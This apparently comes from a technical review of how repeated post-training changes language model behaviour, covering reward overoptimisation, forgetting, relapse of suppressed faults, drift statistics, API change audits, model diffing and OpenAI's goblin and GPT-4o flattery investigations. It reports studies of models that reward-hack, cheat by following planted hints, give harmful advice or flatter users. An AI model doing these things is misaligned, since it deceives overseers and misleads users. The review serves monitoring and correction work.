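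Wolf and colleagues tested whether that choice matters. They ran four training rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. A fixed 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judge, so they could detect overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking in which the policy's score on its own reward model rises while the judge's score falls. In every round, the latest policy generated new pairs of answers for the judge to compare, and the researchers trained a new reward model.

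| What could carry over | Options compared | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, or a combination of all | Little difference with the smallest reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the supervised model, continue from the latest, or blend the weights | Restarting was the most reliable |

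After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point made the judge's average score negative. With repeated rounds and restarts, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Keeping the data from every round helped because each new reward model was trained on both the current policy's answers and the older ones. Gains were small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

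When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Its entropy had also fallen, which left less variety in its outputs for better rewards to reinforce. Blending the old and new weights gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs. Correcting the reward model therefore doesn't always correct a policy that has already learned to exploit the previous reward model.

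Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar contrast with personality traits. They first gave a small Qwen3 model a trait such as superstitious optimism or mystical bliss. In each later cycle of DPO, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. The traits usually grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. When each cycle restarted from the original model, a trait grew in only one case, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

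Because the rejected answers still came from the original model, later cycles increasingly penalised answers that the current model would rarely write. Ren and Sutherland showed that squeezing is worst in this situation, and it may have contributed to the narrowing that Roe and colleagues saw in some runs, where sentences became very short and the style repetitive. Supervised training on the models' own answers, with a restart each time, was safer. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and in one case adding two examples to an initial set of 24 made a trait decline instead of grow.

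Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of the starting weights, because in the runs that continued from the latest policy, the KL reference moved too, which let the policy move further. The preferences were also artificial. Cursor argues that users are much harder to simulate than the computer a coding agent works on, and Wolf and colleagues used a judge with fixed standards. Still, both experiments suggest the same risk for a service that updates its latest checkpoint every few hours. Restarting would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to repeat all the useful training each time.

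Meta's experience shows that real products can improve over many rounds. Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased both how often and how much people used the characters in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, left the number of active users almost unchanged and lowered use per active user by 2.9%. Across the project, the share of answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

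Nie and colleagues attribute the setback to overoptimisation. On prompts from public users, the reward model ranked version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. This limits each step, but a series of moderate gains could still add up to a large change in something the reward model doesn't measure.

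### Skills nobody is training

Training can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under GRPO and supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier performance on those benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more.

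Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition network, whichever training method they used, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

Penalising wrong answers made little difference to how much the models forgot. An on-policy method that only rewarded correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO, which also penalises wrong ones. A method that penalised wrong answers written by another model caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from training on the model's own outputs. This keeps the policy close to where it started, since training can only reinforce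 outputs the model already produces fairly often.

Those experiments used one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five tasks in sequence, all with images: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text.

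| Method | Just after training on each task | After the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| CPO, the paper's method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO caused only about half as much forgetting as supervised training, so the paper qualifies the earlier finding but does not overturn it. But the losses were substantial. After the whole sequence, the model trained with GRPO without a KL penalty scored 15.3% on navigation, down from 20.8% before any of this training.

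The KL penalty helped here, but across three model sizes it didn't reliably improve final accuracy. Luo and colleagues explain that it measures change on the prompts now in training, while forgetting depends on change on the old ones. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The bound is loose for long answers. With 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of only 0.001, it still allows a loss of 71% of the reward range.

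CPO doesn't need prompts from earlier tasks. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most and discourages further changes to them in later training. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

Training rounds based on real use do not exactly match either experiment. A coding model sees broadly similar work in every round, which should protect its common skills. Rare requests, such as help with an obscure programming language, may provide too few examples to maintain a skill, and a KL penalty calculated on ordinary traffic barely reflects changes in how the model handles them.

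### Whether a suppressed fault stays suppressed

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested what happens after penalties stop. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The hint changed answers that the model otherwise got right 26.1% of the time before this training and 70.3% of the time afterwards. The researchers then suppressed the behaviour using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one.

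They continued training the suppressed models in two separate ways, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or on 2,000 examples of the cheating itself.

| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After unrelated training | After renewed cheating lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples of honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO with penalties | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

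Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate of the fault under all three methods, though it stayed well below the original model's rate. PEARL, the method the paper introduces, finished lowest, but in log-odds the three rates rose by almost the same amount, between 0.69 and 0.74. On this measure, PEARL finished lowest because it had suppressed the fault further before the unrelated training, not because the fault returned more slowly.

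PEARL addresses the shortage of examples by storing cheating answers from before suppression, cutting them off at random points and having the current model continue from there. Training rewards or penalises only the continuation. The model therefore keeps practising how to recover from a mistake it would now rarely begin, and the developer avoids repeatedly penalising stored text that has already become improbable.

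The results depended on the model and the fault. GRPO alone did not suppress cheating in the smaller Qwen3-4B, which still cheated 74.8% of the time, but unrelated reasoning training then reduced the rate to 5.2%. In another experiment, He and colleagues suppressed harmful advice that GPT-OSS-20B had started giving after training on insecure code. Unrelated training hardly changed the rate of harmful answers, but 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it from 3.2% to 6.3% in the model suppressed with GRPO and from 3.8% to 14.8% in the model suppressed with supervised training.

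Some apparent relapse has nothing to do with the earlier suppression. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gave several corrected models 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, after which they followed misleading cues more often, but so did the original model after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting the original model's increase, the researchers could not distinguish any corrected Gemma model's relapse from zero. The main comparison by He and colleagues has no such control, so part of the doubling they saw may be a general effect of reasoning training.

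Later training for another goal need not undo a correction either. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to make four open models safer when using simulated tools. Asked to increase a patient's medication without being told the dose, one model had guessed a number and changed the record. After safety training, it asked for the dose. Plaut then trained the models for helpfulness and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

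$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the safety score after the training named in the subscript. A value of 1 means helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84. When safety training came second, it removed almost all of the helpfulness gain. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already have been close to a local optimum for helpfulness, but can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

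Mixing earlier examples into later training, known as replay, can prevent the later training from reversing learned behaviour. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small simulated networks were trained to obey a rule and then trained in a setting that favoured breaking it. Without replay, at the highest learning rate, their probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.7% to 99.9%. With full replay, it stayed at or below 0.01%. Replay also preserves unwanted behaviour, and networks trained with it in the rule-breaking setting first still broke the rule about 10% of the time after long training to obey it.

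*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used replay of old training material to protect a model's score on a difficult science test while training in a new behaviour. Mixing in the old material from the start preserved both the score and the new behaviour. Adding it only afterwards restored the score but weakened the new behaviour. A developer who repairs a forgotten skill in a later round may therefore weaken an earlier correction, unless the repair data also contains examples of the corrected behaviour.

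None of these persistence experiments follows a deployed model through dozens of rounds in which training penalises a fault until it is suppressed, then moves on to other goals. One later stage of training isn't enough to tell whether a relapse levels off. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first unrelated stage raised the log-odds of the fault by 0.7. If every unrelated stage did the same, a fault suppressed to 0.1% would return to about 3% after five stages, but if only the first stage had that effect, it would stay at 0.2%.

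## How to measure a change in behaviour between versions

Suppose a coding model refused 2% of requests in March and 3% in April. The model may have changed, but so may the requests or the software that counts refusals. To measure a change in the model's behaviour, a developer has to hold everything except the model's weights fixed.

### The comparison

The developer keeps the prompts, sampling settings, instructions, tools and grader the same across versions. Each new version answers the same prompts as its predecessor and a frozen copy of the original model.

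Comparing a new version only with its predecessor can miss slow drift, because small changes can accumulate without any single round standing out. Recent damage can go unnoticed if the new version is compared only with the original model. For example, if training cut the rate of a fault from 10% to 4% over twenty rounds and the next round brought it back to 10%, the newest version would look no different from the original, although users had just lost all of the improvement.

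Rerunning the older versions is safer than relying on their stored scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes such differences to the number format, the serving software and how that software carries out each calculation, all of which can shift a model's logits without any change to its weights.

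A fixed prompt set also becomes less representative as users' requests change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The older versions have to answer the fresh prompts too, or a change in the prompts will look like a change in the model.

Kaplan adds a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. In one test of 40 model configurations, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

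Most of this noise came from the models' random sampling. The grader, another language model, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored an answer, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better grader would. A grader's bias matters less when measuring change, because a constant bias affects both versions equally. The exception is changes the grader can't detect, such as a shift from blunt refusals to polite ones when it doesn't recognise polite refusals.

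### What the measures can show

The simplest measure is the rate of a named behaviour, such as refusing or leaving a task unfinished. Unfinished tasks should be counted separately. Suppose the old version solves 800 of 1,000 tasks, fails 150 and leaves 50 unfinished, while the new one solves 760, fails 90 and leaves 150 unfinished. Among finished tasks, the success rate rises from 84% to 89%, even though the new version solves fewer tasks.

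Rates can also hide changes that cancel out. If both versions refuse 5% of prompts but never the same ones, the refusal rate is unchanged while 10% of prompts have a different outcome. *RADE* measures this directly:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for prompt $x$, such as answering or refusing. The measure doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer. With random sampling, it isn't zero even for an unchanged model, so it needs a null test too.

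A developer can avoid sampling noise by comparing the log-probabilities that both versions assign to the same fixed text. This can reveal changes far too small to alter a refusal rate. But a lower log-probability may only mean that the new version would word the answer differently. On average, a model's own outputs are more probable under that model than under any other, so the old version's outputs tend to lose probability after any change, good or bad.

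KL divergence measures the overall size of this shift. To estimate it, the developer samples one output $y_i$ from the new version for each of $n$ prompts $x_i$ and calculates

$$\hat D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

An output with a log-probability of −40 under the new version and −43 under the old one counts as +3 in the average. The true average is never negative, although the values for single outputs can be.

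Samples from the new version are a weak guide to what it has stopped doing. Suppose a behaviour falls from 1% of outputs to one in a million. For that behaviour alone, KL(new‖old), which uses samples from the new version, is 0.010 nats, while KL(old‖new), which uses samples from the old version, is 0.082 nats. Both are worth calculating.

An average can also hide a large change on rare prompts. Suppose the model used to refuse 99% of a certain kind of dangerous request and now refuses 1%. The divergence between the two versions' rates of refusing and complying is 4.5 on those prompts, which is very large. But if they make up one in 10,000 requests, they add only 0.00045 to the average, and a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The developer therefore has to include rare prompts deliberately and report each category separately. Kaplan saw a similar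 problem with an overall alignment score, which did not change in a preliminary run even though one of its seven components fell by about 18 points.

A developer with access to both versions' logits can look for rare failures by exaggerating the difference between the versions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes extrapolating the logits from the new version through the old one and beyond. Suppose a token that begins a harmful answer competes with one alternative, and its log-odds are −7 in the new version and −5 in the old one. Another step of the same size gives −3, which is a probability of 4.7%, compared with 0.7% in the old version and 0.09% in the new one. The failures found this way suggest which prompts to test, but their rate isn't the released model's rate.

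Entropy and pass@k can show that a model's answers have become less varied. Both require either the model's output probabilities or several samples per prompt. Entropy also needs to be paired with a measure of correctness.

### When the answers hide the change

A change in a model can appear in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without appearing in its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful. The non-medical test questions offered the model more resources or influence than its task required, and the aligned response was to decline. The table gives the change in the rate of aligned answers, in percentage points, relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

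| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Answering directly | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower when reasoning was off. Kaplan read the activations with reasoning off and found that they had moved steadily as the share of harmful answers in the training data increased.

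A developer who tested only the default setting would have missed the change, and some users would have seen it as soon as they turned reasoning off to save time. The easiest precaution is to test every setting users can choose. Someone with access to the model's internals can also look for a shift in its activations as an additional warning, but such a shift doesn't show how often behaviour will change.

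### How many outputs a comparison needs

To compare a rate $p_1$ in one version with $p_2$ in another, the number of independent outputs needed from each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 3,800 outputs per version.

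| Change in rate | Outputs per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 2.2% | 81,000 |
| 2% to 2.4% | 21,000 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 13% | 90 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

In the earlier example of the unnecessary apology, one round raised its rate from 2% to 2.4% and ten rounds raised it to 13%. The strongest practical reason to keep the original version is that comparing the tenth version with it would take only about 90 outputs per version, whereas detecting the change from the first round would take 21,000.

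The formula assumes the outputs are independent, but a hundred answers to one prompt provide much less information than single answers to a hundred prompts. Kaplan asked each of 30 questions in six wordings and treated the question as the independent unit. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question removes some noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both.

The smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was 2.8 standard errors, the same 1.96 + 0.84 as in the formula. With reasoning on, when Qwen gave aligned answers about 95% of the time, this was around 3 points on the resource questions. It was 6.5 to 11 points when Qwen answered directly and for a Llama model, whose answers varied more. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A report of "no change"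 is therefore informative only if it also gives the size of change the test could have missed.

### Fifty measures every five hours

A developer who releases a version every five hours makes 4.8 releases a day. If each release is tested on 50 measures at the 5% level, the developer would get an average of 4.8 × 50 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. If the measures are independent, 92% of releases would produce at least one false alarm.

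The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (2025) recommends it for detecting changes in a language model by testing many features of its text. With 50 measures, each test would use a significance level of 0.1% instead of 5%. At most 5% of unchanged releases would then cause a false alarm, or about one every four days at this pace. Detecting the rise from 2% to 3% would require about 8,300 outputs per version instead of 3,800.

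Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is less strict. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. With 50 tests and a 5% limit, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.001k$, then counts the $k$ tests with the smallest p-values as alarms. A single alarm therefore needs a p-value of at most 0.001, but five tests can all count as alarms if each has a p-value of at most 0.005.

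Neither method is valid if a developer keeps checking one stream of results until something looks significant. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested the common practice of comparing a moving window of recent scores with a baseline after every observation. At a nominal 5% level, the practice gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

Sequential tests allow continuous checking. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a version in which the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each new result against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate. For an error rate of 5%, this threshold is 20.

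Suppose the accepted fault rate is 2% and the developer worries about 3%. A running score starts at 1. Each faulty output multiplies it by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each good one by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the expected score stays at 1, because 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1. The chance that the score ever reaches an alarm level of 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. If the true rate is 3%, the score reaches 20 after about 1,350 outputs on average. If the developer tracks 50 measures, raising the alarm level to 1,000 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but detection then takes about 3,100 outputs.

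These figures assume the 2% rate is known. If it has to be estimated from a sample of the previous version's outputs, the comparison needs more data. The wealth also shrinks while the rate stays at 2%, typically to about a seventh of its starting value after 1,000 outputs, so a later change takes longer to detect. The developer can restart the bet at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

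These tests also check for any difference between versions, however small. Every round of training changes the weights, so a large enough sample will always find some difference. A more useful test checks whether the difference is too large. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, added a tolerance to a sequential test so that it detects only changes above a chosen size. They detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts.

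If the grader is a model that someone else may update, it also needs monitoring. *Who Drifted* runs a separate sequential test on a stream of anchor examples to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the system under test. The sequential test caught a slight increase in the grader's leniency that an older type of detector, tuned to avoid false alarms, missed.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

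Outsiders have neither the weights nor the developer's test results, and they may not be able to tell from a product's name which version they are testing. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI says that the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Kaplan reports that the study tested ChatGPT-5 through one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

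In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step.

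In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence of the loss of capability that many readers had inferred from this result. The first version of the original paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". The original paper had also marked GPT-4's code down for the extra text around it without checking whether the code was correct.

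The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always gave the same answer couldn't score 84%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew composites at random, and about four fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognise these easier composites, at least when it wrote out its steps. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

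### Auditing with a single token

Newer audits test only whether the model behind an interface has changed, which makes them very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the test compares averages over ten requests from each period. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance would produce a difference that large.

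The new method's detection score averaged 0.915 across 290 altered copies of five open models. This score is the probability that a changed model looks more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two older methods scored 0.878 and 0.670. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with the new method, compared with $332 and $146 with the older ones. The new method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

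The researchers tracked 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. No provider confirmed a particular change, so the false-alarm rate in practice is unknown. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

A later method needs only the output tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", very short prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, the model should always return the most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

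The audit collects 50 reference answers to each of five prompts for which the model's top answers are equally likely, and later checks each prompt three times. When two answers are tied, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times 25% of the time, so one prompt would give far too many false alarms. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 0.1%. Hourly checks with this method cost $2.20 a year and had a detection score of 0.9. The best competing method that used only output tokens cost $67 a year and scored 0.88.

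In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement by the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The other seven had no such direct confirmation.

An alarm from these audits means that something has changed, perhaps the weights, the hidden instructions or only the hardware. It doesn't necessarily mean that quality has fallen. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another audit of hosted models, found little association between its results and accuracy on a difficult science test. For a product like Cursor's, designed to change every few hours, frequent alarms would be normal, and an outsider would still have to measure particular behaviours.

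### Searching for changes nobody expected

A fixed set of measures can detect only the changes someone thought to measure. Several recent methods instead use one model to describe how two others differ in their answers to the same prompts.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models. In the first, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Software then groups similar differences, and a judge checks each group's description against 500 new prompts. The second method looks for differences in features that another network extracts from the text.

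Both methods showed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That description applied to only 3.4% of the new answer pairs, but it matched the right model in all of them. Only the first method showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because that assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts.

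The methods found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A separate search for the tokens where models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence, found mainly formatting.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had more success with planted changes. They gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instructions. One language model described a possible difference based on 20 pairs of answers. Another used that description to score new answers without being told which model had written them. The researchers controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. In all four runs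 for every persona, at least one description matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other personas. On average, 65% of topics led to a match.

Those personas affected almost everything the models wrote, whereas the assumption about gender hardly appeared. The results are therefore compatible. Both methods will probably miss a change that appears only on rare prompts unless the developer includes such prompts.

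Automatic searches also report many patterns that aren't there. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several searches in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then used half of each search's queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them on fresh outputs.

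They scored the evidence for each candidate with an e-value, which works like the final wealth in the betting test. With 50 candidates and a false discovery rate of at most 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 500, while ten discoveries need only 50 each. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the intended level, but the searches also found 36% fewer real patterns on average. A new method, DISCO, recovered some of that loss by adjusting the threshold to the number of candidates it had tested.

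### Comparing the insides of two checkpoints

A developer can also look for unexpected changes in the network itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*) ran models on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into the tokens it most resembled. Adding the average to the model's activations during generation produced text similar to the fine-tuning data.

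An AI agent given these results correctly identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models after at most five further prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. However, the 33 models had been trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent reliably identified the aim, and broad chat training left few traces or none. Training on users' reactions to all kinds of requests is more like the broad case, so the 91% is weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

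*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits on fixed texts. It can use small changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so it doesn't depend on one strong signal in the activations.

Crosscoders are meant to give a fuller list of the differences between two models. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to describe both models' activations with one dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept. A feature that only one model uses marks a possible difference. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this change recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually gave more false positives. They suggest that comparing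 internal features might have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update before its release, but they did not test this.

Some apparent differences come from the dictionary, not the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example with known factors. In it, a difference between shared and exclusive features appeared with a small dictionary and disappeared when the dictionary was much larger than the number of factors. Kaplan's null test would be useful here too, because any difference the method reports between two copies of the same checkpoint is false.

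## How changes are caught, traced and undone

A developer that knows a model's behaviour has changed still needs training records to find the cause. OpenAI has published two investigations of this kind. One traced a habit of mentioning goblins to a single reward. The other examined why the company, despite some of its testers' doubts, released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

### The goblins

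The goblin case concerns a misplaced positive reward, not a penalty, but it shows how to trace a reward's effects, and tracing works the same way for penalties. It also shows how those effects can spread beyond the condition in which the reward was given.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and the check might not have covered those words without the researcher's request.

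The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, had a prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained part of the difference. But mentions seemed to grow with each new model, so OpenAI suspected training. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave outputs with either word higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

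Comparing outputs within a task rules out some false leads. A request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a tax question, and it may also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons. The comparison within a task is also close to the one that training makes. In a simple model where each output has its own logit and a small update adds $\eta$ times the reward to it, the share $p$ of outputs that contain the word changes according to

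$$\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \eta\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the rewards of outputs with and without the word. For a rare word, a rise of 175% is an increase of about 1 in log-odds. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the gap in reward is only 0.05, 200 updates are enough to produce it.

OpenAI gives neither the size of the gap nor the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with the creature outputs ahead in 16. If each dataset were a coin toss, they would be ahead in 16 or more 1.3% of the time. A search through 20 irrelevant rewards would then have almost a one in four chance of finding at least one result this lopsided. But the production data had already pointed to Nerdy, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

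This still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A proportional rise is easy to miss where the word is rare. If mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of outputs with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, the second increase would add only two mentions per 10,000 outputs. A penalty may spread in the same way, so an auditor should also test the model in conditions where nobody applied the penalty.

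The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples can pick up the habit without any reward for it.

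OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. Much of that fall would have happened even if the model had not changed. If Nerdy's users had moved to settings with the average rate of all other responses, total mentions would have dropped by about 66%. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

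### The GPT-4o update

Users' negative ratings did play a part in the second case. OpenAI tests many adjustments to ChatGPT separately, then combines them in one updated model. The April 2025 update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

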